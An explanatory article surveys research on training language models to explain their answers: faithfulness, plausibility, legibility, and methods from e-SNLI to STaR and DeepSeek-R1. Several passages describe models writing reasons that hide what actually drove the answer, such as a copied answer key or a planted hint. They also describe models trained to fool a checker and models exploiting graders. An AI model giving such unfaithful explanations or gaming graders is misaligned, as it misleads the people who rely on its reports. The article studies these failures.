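# Making AI answers explainable: training language models to give correct answers with reasons

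## What it means for an answer to come with reasons

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large collection of writing. After this stage, a model can be difficult to use and can produce harmful text, according to *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, so developers train it further. People now often want a model to give reasons with its answer, such as the steps of a calculation or the symptoms behind a suggested diagnosis. Even when the answer is right, the reasons can be wrong, unreadable or unrelated to how the model arrived at it. Some researchers therefore train models to write better reasons, while others test whether those reasons reflect the process that produced the answer.

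### How the text comes about

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model produces both its answer and its explanation this way. Lyu (2024) concludes in *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models* that nothing in this process requires the model to reach its answer by the reasoning its explanation describes.

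The gap is easiest to see when the explanation comes after the answer. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, write this case as two equations, with $X$ for the prompt, $Y$ for the answer and $Z$ for the explanation:

$$Y = f_\theta(X, U_Y), \qquad Z = g_\theta(X, Y, U_Z)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The two $U$ terms cover whatever else affects the output, such as habits picked up from the training data or randomness in choosing tokens. The second equation includes the answer $Y$ but not $U_Y$, the term for whatever else drove that answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, grants that the information behind an answer may be stored in the model's parameters or its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. But the explanation is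 a further computation that is not guaranteed to use that information. The model could construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone. This is post-hoc rationalization, in which the model composes reasons to fit an answer it reached on other grounds.

### Four properties that can fail separately

Lyu illustrates several methods with a short word problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make a day? The answer is $18.

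When a model gives an answer with reasons, its response can have four properties. The answer can be correct. The reasons can be valid, meaning that each step follows from the earlier steps and the writer's reading of the question. The reasons can also be legible, which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* as clear and easy to check, so that a reader would spot any error. Finally, the explanation can be faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Each invented case below lacks only one of these properties.

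| What fails | What the model writes | How the model got its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs; 9 × $2 = $18 | By this calculation |
| Correctness | The muffins use other eggs, so 16 − 3 = 13; 13 × $2 = $26 | By this calculation |
| Validity | 16 eggs plus $2 makes $18 | By adding the two numbers |
| Legibility | 10000 − 11 − 100 = 1001; shift; 10010 | By this calculation, in binary |
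| Faithfulness | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs; 9 × $2 = $18 | By copying "18" from an answer key that someone left in the prompt |

The $26 case depends on using "valid" in the logician's sense, in which valid steps can start from a false premise. A reader can also check the premises against the question. If the premises match it and every step is valid, the answer must be correct, and much of the hope for training on reasons rests on that fact.

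Written reasoning can be faithful without being valid. The model that adds eggs to dollars reasons terribly, but its written steps accurately report how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to making validity part of faithfulness. It sets four conditions for written reasoning: its steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on it, it leaves out no critical cause, and it is sound. The paper concedes that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but then calls the four conditions jointly necessary. The concession seems right, because an auditor who wants to know why a model fails needs a faithful report of bad reasoning more than a sound argument the model never used.

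Legibility depends on the reader. Programmers know that moving every digit of a binary number one place to the left doubles it, so they can check the fourth line of the table in a few seconds, while most other people can't check it.

When a model copies the answer key, it writes exactly what it would have written had it done the sum, so a reader can't tell the two apart. Telling them apart requires changing the key to "26" and seeing whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case with a right triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13 cm. The perimeter is 30 cm, but if the prompt claims that the sides sum to 32, a model may report 32 without mentioning that claim. A reader can catch this error by adding up the sides, but when the planted answer is correct, there is no error to find. In Eftekharizadeh's experiments, a planted expert opinion raised the rate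 of a chosen wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models, whose explanations seldom mentioned the opinion.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Later work often returns to this distinction. Plausibility also differs from legibility, because a smooth argument can persuade a reader who would have struggled to check it.

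Their warning example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the actual cause of the prediction. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to discount it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

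Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings can't show whether an explanation is faithful to how the model decided, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people make decisions doesn't test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although by design the highlights have no connection to how the model decided.

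How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. Kirchner and colleagues treat legibility and an account of the model's reasoning as separate goods, and hold that correctness matters more than understanding, especially in high-stakes settings. That is hard to dispute for the egg problem, since anyone can redo the sum. But nobody can check today whether a defendant will reoffend, so the model's actual grounds are a large part of what the judge can examine.

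Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation loses information because it only approximates a process. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think researchers will likely never find a strictly faithful explanation, and they ask for graded measures to determine when an explanation is faithful enough to use. Researchers also cannot observe faithfulness directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rely on proxies with different assumptions, and that the results can vary across tasks and models.

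*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) turns one such proxy into the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Someone who reads the egg calculation will predict an answer of $10 if the ducks lay 12 eggs. The model that did the sum gives $10, while the one that copies the answer key still gives $18. This test involves a human reader again, but the score depends on whether the reader's prediction is correct, not on their opinion of the explanation.

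### Reporting a cause and being one

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) found that researchers use "faithfulness" in two senses. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model made its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires that the answer depend on the written reasoning.

A model's written reasoning can be a cause of its answer only if it comes first, as in a chain of thought, which is reasoning text written before the final answer. An explanation written afterwards may still accurately report what caused the answer.

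The working a model writes out may not be how it reached its answer. One way to check is to change a step and let the model continue. Suppose a model writes "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" and then has to multiply by $2. If the 9 is changed to an 8, a model that relies on its own text will answer $16. A model that settled on $18 when it read the question will still answer $18, because its answer didn't depend on the working.

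It also isn't enough for the answer to depend on the written reasoning, because that reasoning can omit what shaped it. Suppose the model reads the leaked key, writes a calculation designed to end in 18, and then takes its answer from the calculation. Changing the calculation would change the answer, but the text never mentions the key. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason at length, requires both that the reasoning, explanation and answer take a consistent stance and that inserting different reasoning changes the model's later reasoning or its answer. The key-driven calculation could meet both conditions, since neither covers causes that the text leaves out.

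Barez and colleagues reject chain of thought as a sufficient explanation, but they also present a good argument for the other side. On a hard enough task, the model needs its intermediate steps, so the text is part of the computation that causes the answer. They accept that faithfulness therefore has to be judged task by task. The argument probably applies only weakly to the egg problem, since a capable model can likely produce $18 without writing anything down.

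### Two ways to train a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. The trainer collects prompts with the desired outputs and adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of those outputs more probable. *Instruction Tuning*, from the Canadian AI institute Amii, gives the example of a model that learns to answer reading-comprehension questions from a dataset of passages and questions. If the outputs contain worked solutions, the model learns to write worked solutions. Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2024), in *Show Me How It's Done*, trained models on data that explained the outputs, and report that even models with 60 million parameters, tiny by current standards, benefited substantially. But a person who writes out the egg sum describes how a person does it, which may not be how the model does it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that nobody can supply a faithful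 explanation as a training example, for the same reason that nobody can grade one by eye.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of copying examples. A rule scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so the result depends on what the rule checks. An outcome-only reward checks the final answer and ignores the reasoning, so on the egg problem the proper calculation, the eggs-plus-dollars sum, the binary and the copied key all get full reward. Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model on grade-school math for correctness alone raised its accuracy but made its solutions difficult for people to evaluate under time pressure.

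### The case for fine-tuning for comprehension

The obvious response is to reward the reasons as well. One name for this is "fine-tuning for comprehension", which here means training that rewards reasons another reader, human or model, can follow or verify. The phrase has no settled definition and could also describe teaching a model to comprehend passages, as in Amii's example. Ballout and colleagues' "fine-tuning with explanations" is closely related, but it rewards the model for imitating the explanations in the data, without checking whether they make sense to a reader.

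The argument that this should also favor correct answers starts from the hypothesis that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, which Kirchner and colleagues call central to many proposals for supervising AI systems. Suppose a competent reader checks each solution and accepts or rejects it. The reader doesn't have to be able to solve the problem alone. The model can give a flawless argument for the right answer to the egg problem, but any argument for a wrong answer contains a false premise or a bad step that the model has to get past the reader. If the reader catches enough of these, wrong answers get less reward than right ones, and training moves the model toward right ones.

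Let $a$ be the chance that the reader accepts the model's best case for the right answer, and $b$ the chance that the reader accepts its best case for a wrong one. Rewarding acceptance favors correctness only while $a > b$. Reinforcement learning favors whatever scores highest, so $b$ depends on the errors the reader is most likely to miss. A reader who is good at catching accidental slips may be much worse at catching those.

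Training can make a model better at fooling readers. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model for wrong solutions that convinced a smaller checking model, and people's accuracy in judging those solutions fell as training went on. They did this to make the checker more robust, and their reward for helpful solutions depended on the known correct answer as well as the checker's approval. A reward based on approval alone would not directly depend on whether the answer was correct.

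The argument has another weakness, which even a perfect reader would not fix. The reasons a reader can follow may not be the ones that produced the answer. If the model with the leaked key admits that the prompt contains a key and that the key gives $18, its explanation is faithful and easy to follow, but a reader checking the math will find none and mark it down. The same reader would give the tidy calculation full marks. A model trained on those grades would stop admitting that it copied but keep copying. Cheah and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier method that rewards explanations for leading an outside judge to the correct answer. They argue that it optimizes for persuasive justifications, which may discourage the model from disclosing its own biases.

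Some researchers would accept that trade. Barez and colleagues illustrate this position with a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it from textbook medicine. The textbook reasons still help a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. But if a later patient resembles the training cases and has a different disease, the model may copy again and write an equally fluent justification. The doctor, having read only textbook reasons, would have no warning that the model was matching cases.

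## Fine-tuning on answers paired with written reasons

The most direct way to get reasons out of a model is to put them in its training data. A trainer collects triples of a question, its correct answer and written reasons, and joins the answer and the reasons into one target text for supervised fine-tuning. If $q$ is the question and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the tokens of the target, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower this number:

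$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(s_t \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

It depends on nothing about the model except the probabilities it gives to those tokens.

Crowdworkers wrote the reasons for the early datasets, which is slow and expensive, so some trainers now use a stronger language model instead, or have the model being trained write its own. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) compared these sources in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* by placing explanations in prompts as worked examples. On classification tasks, explanations from another language model were competitive with human ones. They didn't train any models on the explanations, so this is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

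### Reasons before the answer or after it

The trainer also has to choose an order. With $a$ for the answer and $r$ for the reasons, the two orders split the same probability in different ways:

$$p(a, r \mid q) = p(a \mid q)\, p(r \mid q, a) = p(r \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, r)$$

The two products are equal, so a model that matched the data perfectly would behave the same in either order. Real models don't match the data perfectly, and the order determines what text the model can use when it writes each part.

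If the answer comes first, the model has to produce "$18" for the egg problem directly from the question, but a user who only wants the answer can stop the model there. Putting the reasons first lets the model write "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" and then only have to double 9, but the user waits longer for the answer, and a mistake in the reasons can carry over into it.

### Three early experiments

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) tried both orders on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise contradicts it, and "neutral" otherwise. More than 6,000 crowdworkers wrote explanations for an existing dataset of 570,000 pairs. In one pair, the premise describes an adult holding a stick, and the hypothesis describes the adult walking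 away empty-handed. The worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands.

Camburu and colleagues' baseline, a small network that predates today's language models, labeled 84.01% of the test pairs correctly. A version that wrote an explanation after its label scored 83.96%, so adding explanations barely reduced accuracy. But when they graded this model's explanations for 80 pairs it had labeled correctly, they found only 34.68% of them correct.

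To put the explanation before the label, they used two networks. The first wrote an explanation, and the second chose a label from that explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.59%, while the share of correct explanations rose to 49.8%. With a better explanation network, the figures were 81.71% and 64.27%. The change in order may not account for the whole rise in correct explanations, since they had selected the label-first model for its labels and the explanation networks for their text.

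Camburu and colleagues take the result as grounds for more trust that the two-network design's correct labels rest on the right reasons. The design guarantees that the label depends on the explanation's text, but not that it depends on the argument in that text. A network that read only the human explanations predicted the label correctly 96.83% of the time, and phrasing alone can reveal the label. For example, explanations for neutral pairs often began with "Just because". In one test pair, the premise is that a doctor and her assistant look through medical manuals, and the hypothesis is that a man is eating a sandwich. All three models correctly chose "contradiction", but two of their explanations scored zero. One claimed that a person can't look at "a medical and a book at the same time". At least one of the two failures must have come from a two-network model, whose second network therefore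 reached the right label from a worthless argument.

Writing the explanation before the answer looked more promising on commonsense questions. In *Explain Yourself!*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected human explanations for multiple-choice questions such as what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends (answer: "have fun"). They fine-tuned one language model to write explanations like these and passed its output to a second model, which picked the answer. Accuracy on the validation questions rose from 63.8% to 72.6%.

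The gain disappeared when the test's organizers released a harder version with five choices per question instead of three. On that version the method scored 55.7%, a point below the same answering model without explanations. In many of the failures, the generated explanation contained the right answer but the answering model chose another. Yet the answering model could also follow a bad explanation. When Rajani and colleagues replaced 50 explanations with misleading ones, accuracy on those questions fell from 60% to 30%.

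In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) dropped the separate networks. They started from T5, a Google model already trained on a large amount of web text, and put the word "explain" in front of the input whenever they wanted reasons. If the input was "explain sentiment:" followed by a movie review that complained about the acting, the target output was "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without the word "explain", the target was just "negative". This let them train on a mix of examples with and without explanations.

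Their largest model, with 11 billion parameters, scored 92.3% on e-SNLI, where the earlier best was 91.6%, and 99.0% on movie reviews, where the earlier best was 92.2%. It scored about a point below the earlier best on the commonsense questions and a reading-comprehension test. With only 100 training explanations, it matched the wording of e-SNLI's human explanations more closely than Camburu and colleagues' models had. But with 100 examples of quoting the supporting passages from a movie review, it scored near zero on that task.

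Narang and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each explanation supported its label. On e-SNLI, 90% of the model's explanations did, compared with 78% of the human explanations it had learned from. On the commonsense questions, only 30% of the model's explanations and 16% of the human ones did, partly because many of the human explanations in that dataset are nonsense. One worker had justified the answer "cooties" with "american horror comedy film directed". These ratings measure plausibility, and Narang and colleagues acknowledge that their model could generate a reasonable-sounding explanation that has little to do with how it reached its prediction.

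### When written steps raise accuracy

In these experiments, explanations mostly left accuracy where it was or lowered it. An observation about hamburgers and good times may justify an answer, but it doesn't compute anything the answer needs. Ballout and colleagues trained T5 models on explanations that do. Their puzzles are nested lists of operations, such as

$$\text{MIN}(5, 20, \text{MAX}(12, 26, \text{MED}(1, 23, \text{SUM}(15, 27, 1))))$$

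The sum is 43, and the puzzle uses only the last digit, 3. The median of 1, 23 and 3 is 3, the maximum of 12, 26 and 3 is 26, and the minimum of 5, 20 and 26 is 5. The short explanation lists each operation with its result. The medium version also includes the numbers involved, and the long one describes every step in sentences. All three put the answer at the end.

| Parameters | No explanation | Short | Medium | Long |
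|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 65.1% | 70.6% | 82.2% | 87.8% |
| 220 million | 65.3% | 97.2% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| 770 million | 65.9% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 3 billion | 65.8% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 99.3% |

When trained without explanations, the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, did no better than the smallest, with 60 million. When trained with explanations, the smallest model beat the largest model trained without them by 22 points. The smallest model still gained the least from every kind of explanation, but it benefited much more from added detail. Moving from short to long explanations raised its score by 17.2 points and the largest model's by only 0.4.

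A harder set of puzzles, made up entirely of sums, shows the same pattern. Without explanations, no model did better than guessing. With short explanations, the largest model reached 98.3%, but the smallest got 11.3%, still no better than guessing. Long explanations raised the smallest model to 75.7%.

On the mixed puzzles, the 770-million-parameter model also learned about as much from 2,000 explained examples as from 98,000 unexplained ones. When trained with explanations, it was 91.2% accurate on puzzles up to twice as long as those it had trained on, compared with 63.5% without explanations. But models trained on the numbers 0 to 9 did badly on numbers up to 29, with or without explanations, so even those trained with explanations had learned something narrower than the written procedure. These puzzles are also unusual in that a program can generate perfect steps for them, which isn't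 possible for most questions people ask.

### What imitation leaves out

These methods train a model to imitate explanations written by someone else. The crowdworkers for both *e-SNLI* and *Explain Yourself!* saw the correct answer before they explained it, so their explanations justify an answer they were given. More importantly, the target explanations were fixed before training began, so they can't depend on how the model gets its answers.

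In one e-SNLI pair, the premise is that someone is getting ready to roll a bowling ball, and the hypothesis is that a person is napping on the couch. Narang and colleagues' model labeled the pair a contradiction and gave a good reason, that nobody can do both at once. But hypotheses in this dataset that contain the word "sleeping" are mostly contradictions, so a model could learn to choose the label from sleep-related words without using the premise. Training would still push it to write the sensible explanation. The formula at the start of this section gives the same score to a model that compares the sentences and one that relies on the word, if they assign the target text the same probability.

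Camburu and colleagues partly answer this. They trained networks on the hypothesis alone, and these networks got 66 of 100 labels right but earned credit for only 6.83 correct explanations out of 100. An explanation is therefore much harder to get right from stray cues than a label is. So a model that gives good explanations has used both sentences by the time it explains, though it may still have ignored the premise when it chose the label.

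The wording of an explanation may not show whether it was written before or after the answer. Rajani and colleagues trained two versions of their explanation writer, one that received the answer in its prompt and one that wrote its explanation before any answer existed. The two versions often produced identical text, and people who saw only the explanation could guess the model's answer 42% of the time in both cases.

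Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, trained five language models to imitate a simple formula that multiplies eight numbers by eight fixed weights, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. Each model learned to give a bare answer on one command and a worked explanation on another. The explanations worked through the sum and ended in the right output at least 99% of the time. The bare answers were right 47 to 64% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time.

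So the models had learned to write out the calculation almost perfectly, but their answers didn't come from it. A reader couldn't tell this from the explanations alone.

### Deriving both from shared reasoning

Cahlik and colleagues' remedy is to have the model write a short reasoning sequence first and then use it twice. They call this a joint predict-explain approach. With $q$ for the question and $M$ for the model, the reasoning $R$, answer $A$ and explanation $E$ are

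$$R = M(q), \qquad A = M(q, R, \text{ANSWER}), \qquad E = M(q, R, \text{EXPLAIN})$$

Neither the answer nor the explanation appears in the equation for the other, so the model can't write the explanation to fit an answer it has already given, though it could still fit both to the reasoning.

One of their tasks is a made-up mortgage rule that they applied to real applications. An applicant aged 25 to 34 with an income of $83,000 asks for $115,000. The loan is 92.266% of the property's value, and the applicant's debts are below 20% of income. The reasoning sequence for this case is just "1,0,0,0,1". Each of the first four digits can be read as whether a value is above its threshold:

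- 1: the loan-to-value ratio is above 79%.
- 0: income is below $110,000.
- 0: the applicant is no older than 34.
- 0: the debt-to-income ratio is no more than 40%.

The last 1 stands for the decision to issue the mortgage. The model states that decision when told to answer, and turns the digits back into sentences when told to explain.

With the shared reasoning, the answer and the explanation gave the same decision on all 200 test applications for all five models. Without it, they agreed in 82 to 87.5% of cases. The share of correct answers also rose, from 81–86.5% to 97–100%.

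Agreement between a model's answer and its explanation is weak evidence of faithfulness on its own, because the model could guess the last digit and fill in the other four without using them. Two further results make this less likely. Cahlik and colleagues randomly flipped digits in one model's reasoning, and almost all the changes carried through to its answers and explanations. On a harder task with seven decisions in a row, the same model's accuracy fell from 99.5% at the first decision to 74.5% at the seventh. Its final answers were also 74.5% correct, as one would expect if errors in the steps carried through to the answer.

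On the harder task, adding the compressed reasoning also reduced the share of explanations that ended in the right decision, from at least 97.5% to between 71.5 and 87.5%, because the explanations now repeated the mistakes in the digits. For an auditor this is arguably an improvement, since an explanation that shares the answer's mistake reveals more about the answer than a correct but unconnected explanation does.

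### One decision, two audiences

A lender may need to explain the same decision to a loan officer and to the applicant. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) built LEXMA, a training method for producing both explanations, and tested it on US mortgage applications from 2024. The model they trained, Qwen3-4B, writes private reasoning, then an explanation, then the decision.

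Training has three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 applications, with explanations written by GPT-5 instead of people. Whenever GPT-5's decision differed from the lender's actual one, GPT-5 was asked to find its mistake and try again. The other two stages use reinforcement learning, which compares several responses to the same application and favors those that score above the group's average. In the second stage, a response scores 1 if its decision matches the lender's and 0 otherwise. The third stage rewards messages to applicants for being polite and for staying at or below an eighth-grade reading level, regardless of the decision.

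To keep the third stage from undoing the second, Cheng and colleagues trained a separate adapter, a small set of added parameters, for each. They froze the correctness adapter while they trained the tone adapter. The model uses only the correctness adapter to write messages to loan officers, and both adapters to write messages to applicants.

Three loan professionals preferred the trained model's explanation to the original model's in 24 of 30 comparisons, and members of the public did so in 418 of 536. These preferences reflect how plausible the explanations seemed, and the trained model's better decisions probably influenced them. Cheng and colleagues did not directly test whether the explanations are faithful. They argue that rewarding correct decisions also rewards the explanations that lead to them, but the model's private reasoning comes before the explanation and could determine the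 decision by itself.

They also report that tone training left the decisions essentially unchanged, relying on the F1 score, which stayed at 0.893 for applicants. But F1 doesn't count correct denials, and both precision and recall changed considerably. Precision, the share of the model's approvals that the lender had also approved, fell from 0.898 to 0.830. Recall, the share of the lender's approvals that the model also approved, rose from 0.889 to 0.967. Since lenders approved about 75% of the applications, these numbers imply that the model went from approving about 74% of them to about 87%. Among applications the lender had denied, the share the model approved rose from about 30% to 59%.

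The version for loan officers approves about 74%, so the officer and the applicant would get different decisions on at least 13% of applications, which is the problem the two adapters were meant to prevent. Freezing the correctness adapter wasn't enough, because the tone adapter changes the explanation the model writes before the decision and is still active when the model writes the decision itself. Cheng and colleagues could avoid this by having the model decide first and write the applicant's message afterwards, but then the explanation in the message would be written to fit the decision.

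## Learning reasons from correct answers alone

Most question-and-answer datasets don't include written reasons. A model can still learn to reason from them if it writes its own reasoning and training favors the reasoning that leads to the known answer. A program can compare the final answer with the key, so nobody has to write reasons or grade them. But because only the answer is checked, training doesn't take into account whether a reader could follow the reasoning.

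### Keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

In *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and about ten worked examples. They then repeated this loop:

1. For every question in the training set, the model sees the worked examples and writes reasoning followed by an answer.
2. If the answer is correct, the trainer keeps the reasoning.
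3. If the answer is wrong, the trainer adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes new reasoning. The trainer keeps this reasoning if it ends in the correct answer, and deletes the hint from the saved example.
4. The trainer fine-tunes the original model on everything kept, and the loop starts again with the fine-tuned model.

*Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes the last step as standard supervised fine-tuning and lists several later methods that adopted the loop. Without the hints, the loop also approximates reinforcement learning. With $x_i$ for a question, $y_i$ for its correct answer, and $\hat r_i$ and $\hat y_i$ for the reasoning and answer the model writes, the direction in which training moves the parameters is

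$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Attempts with wrong answers therefore contribute nothing, and the reasoning does not affect the weight of attempts with right answers.

Hints let the model learn from questions it can't already answer. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. The model then only has to argue for that answer. Zelikman and colleagues call this "rationalization", and it is post-hoc rationalization in the sense used here, since the prompt gives the answer before the model writes any reasons. Once the trainer deletes the hint, the example looks as if the model had reasoned its way to the answer, although a faithful explanation would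 have mentioned the hint.

The finished model's reasoning need not be post hoc, since the model gets no hints and writes its reasons first. Its answers may well depend on those reasons. But a variant trained with some hints left in the data apparently learned from such examples that the hint was always right, whatever its own argument implied. One question says that Billy bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France, and asks where he might have been. The dataset's answer is "train station". The model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, and that the answer was therefore "train station".

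On the five-choice commonsense questions that Rajani and colleagues' method had failed on, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, about the same as a GPT-3 model roughly 30 times as large that had trained on answers alone. On grade-school math, STaR scored 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for training on answers alone, and hints made little difference. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since a model a quarter of GPT-J's size reached 79% on the same math dataset in a 2026 experiment described below.

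### Right answers from bad reasoning

STaR's filter is only as reliable as the link between correct answers and good reasoning. When the model added long numbers digit by digit, a mistake in the working nearly always produced a wrong sum. But a random guess on a five-choice question is right 20% of the time, and simple tricks such as picking the choice closest in meaning to the question raise this to about 30%.

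A rough calculation shows how much unsound reasoning the filter could keep. Suppose sound reasoning always gives the right answer and unsound reasoning gives it 20% of the time. GPT-J scored 36.6% before training, so about 21% of its attempts would be sound, and another 16% would be unsound but still reach the right answer. About 43% of the reasoning kept in the first round would then be unsound. If unsound reasoning gave the right answer 30% of the time, that share would rise to 74%.

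Zelikman and colleagues list examples of bad reasoning that ended in correct answers. When asked where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs home, the model wrote "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree". They also tried sampling more varied attempts from the model instead of giving it hints. This produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and on addition problems the model's written working eventually became meaningless and the model stopped improving. They warn that yes-or-no questions would let through even more bad reasoning, and they leave open how to filter it out.

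### DeepSeek-R1 and readable reasoning

Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used an outcome-based reward on a much larger scale in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). They trained a model called R1-Zero without first showing it any worked solutions. The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the reward as the sum of two equally weighted parts. The accuracy part depends on whether the final answer matches the key or, for programming problems, whether the code passes a set of tests. The format part depends on whether the model puts its reasoning between two markers. Neither part depends on what the reasoning says. The team left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They also chose not to have another model grade the reasoning, because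 they had seen models learn to exploit such graders.

For each question, R1-Zero writes 16 responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_{16}$. Training then makes each response more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose the question is the egg problem and all 16 responses follow the format. Four reach $18 by the proper calculation, four by adding eggs to dollars, and four by working in binary. The other four answer $26. Each response that answers $18 gets an advantage of about 0.58, and each that answers $26 gets about −1.73, so training reinforces the nonsensical sum as strongly as the proper calculation.

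On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses became longer, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. It also began to check its work and try alternative approaches. Nobody had directly trained it to do this, but checking makes a right answer more likely, so rewarding right answers encourages checking. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

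To fix this, the team built DeepSeek-R1. They first fine-tuned the starting model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included R1-Zero's own reasoning after human annotators had filtered and corrected it. During reinforcement learning, they added a language-consistency reward:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

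The team found that this reward slightly lowered performance, but kept it because people prefer the more readable text. Fine-tuning on readable examples lowered performance more at first. The AIME score after that stage was 59.0%, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Later training raised it to 79.8%. The finished model still scored below R1-Zero on a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% versus 75.8%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% versus 88.1%). The two models differ in too many ways for these gaps to show how much making the text readable lowered performance.

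The language reward also covers very little of what makes reasoning legible. "16 eggs plus $2 makes $18" is entirely in English, but it makes no sense as reasoning. When the team later trained R1 for helpfulness, they scored only the summary that follows the reasoning, to avoid interfering with it. A user who reads only the summary therefore sees text shaped by a reward that wasn't applied to the reasoning.

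### Measuring language drift

Kirchner and colleagues' finding that correctness-only training made math solutions harder for people to judge suggests that R1-Zero wasn't an isolated case. In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tried to explain why this happens. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they study the version that rewards only a correct final answer. They define a model's language drift as

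$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\big(P^{(HL)}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $P^{(HL)}(\cdot \mid x)$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers people would write for question $x$, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's distribution. The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows without limit as the model gives less and less probability to things people would write.

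Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome-only training puts no limit on drift. Their example is a model that answers every question correctly, but first writes whatever reasoning a person would be least likely to write. Mixing more and more of this model into the original never lowers the reward, while the drift grows without bound. They also prove that supervised fine-tuning does limit drift, because a model that moves too far from the text in its dataset gets a worse training score. Neither proof predicts how far a real model will drift, and Sullivan and Koller note that a particular supervised run could drift further than a reinforcement learning run.

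They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They take this to suggest that the most advanced models can't keep readable reasoning without losing performance, but that doesn't follow. People sometimes get the egg problem wrong, so under this definition a model that always writes the textbook calculation and answers $18 has drifted infinitely far from human language. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this proof can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems most people get wrong, a model that wrote as people do would have to follow wrong reasoning with right answers, so its words would no longer have their usual meaning. But people can often follow a solution they would never have written. The definition measures how likely people are to write a text, not whether they can check it, which is what legibility requires.

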